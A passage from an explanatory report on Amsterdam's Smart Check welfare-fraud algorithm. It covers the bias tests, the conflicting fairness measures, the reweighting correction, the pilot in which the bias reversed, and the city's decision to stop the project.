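Amsterdam tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality 30 per cent more often than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western nationality. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

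The city had defined fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of every group. Lighthouse Reports compared this measure with three others, using the first model's results:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group that it wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
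| Share of flagged people with nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. The measures disagree partly because the two groups differed. The figures imply that 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants in this data had nothing to investigate, compared with 40 per cent of the non-Dutch, though biased investigators may have contributed to the difference.

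The city's measure therefore could not guarantee equal treatment of people who had done nothing wrong. If the model had wrongly flagged 15 per cent of all applicants in each group, it would have met the city's definition. But among applicants with nothing to investigate, it would have flagged about 28 per cent of the Dutch and 37 per cent of the non-Dutch.

This is a problem for the proposal to use skewed errors as a trigger. At least one measure will often look skewed, and an agency could publish only the one that makes its system look fair. A better rule would require agencies to publish the underlying numbers for each group, so that readers can calculate all four rates.

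### The correction and the pilot

The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Here is how this can work with invented numbers, for 100 past applicants from each group:

| Group and label | Cases | Weight of each case | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, needed investigation | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, did not | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, needed investigation | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
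| Non-Western, did not | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

After weighting, nationality no longer predicts the label in the training data, so the model is less likely to rely on inputs that stand in for it. In testing, the corrected model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and the city found it 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between parents and other applicants grew, as did the gap on the last measure in the earlier table.

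Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that removing bias against migrants as a whole might leave the model biased against subgroups such as migrant women. Bias against such subgroups is also harder to test for, because each contains fewer people.

In the pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in the spring and summer of 2023 (published dates differ). The bias reversed:

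| Comparison | Caseworkers | First model | Model in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and non-Dutch | Wrongly flagged Dutch people more often | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch people 30% more often | Wrongly flagged Dutch people more often |
| Women and men | Wrongly flagged women more often | Wrongly flagged men 14% more often | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often |

Lighthouse Reports also found that Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a difference the city had not looked for.

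Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, or 22 per cent more women. If the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least this large would still appear about 15 per cent of the time. A pilot of this size was probably too small to settle whether Smart Check discriminated.

Reports disagree about Smart Check's accuracy. The journalists found that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at choosing whom to flag. openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. The journalists' account is more convincing because they published the numbers behind their analysis and explained that the 0.56 threshold was too low for a population with far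 fewer problem cases than the training data. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not necessarily have removed the bias.

### What openness achieved

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because he could not be certain it did not discriminate. De Zwart had recommended stopping it earlier that month. Some of the team had wanted another year of testing, but the city council agreed with Groot Wassink the following April. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

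The city discovered the problem through its own tests, which it could have run in secret, so openness mattered more for how it responded. Groot Wassink later said it would have been very hard to justify a biased algorithm to the council, where other parties would rightly have criticised it. A city that had kept its results private would have found it easier to continue with the algorithm. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

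Outsiders could also check the city's account because the city was open about Smart Check. When the journalists asked for the system's code and documents in 2023, the city released them immediately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city could not share applicants' records under privacy law, so the journalists wrote tests, and officials ran them on the real data and returned totals for eight demographic characteristics. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. But the journalists still received far more information than the judges in the SyRI case had.

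None of this produced a fairer or more accurate way to check applications. The city went back to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision to use a biased process. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said that year that the city would not use AI to assess applicants again.

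In April 2026 the researcher Hilde Weerts told Cursor, in *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, that discrimination can only really be established after it has happened. Amsterdam's experience partly supports her. Its first test revealed bias before the model affected anyone, but tests of the corrected model did not predict the pilot's results.

The public record of Smart Check is also incomplete. Its entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but does not include the reason the city stopped using it. The entry still contains the city's claims from before the pilot that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do.
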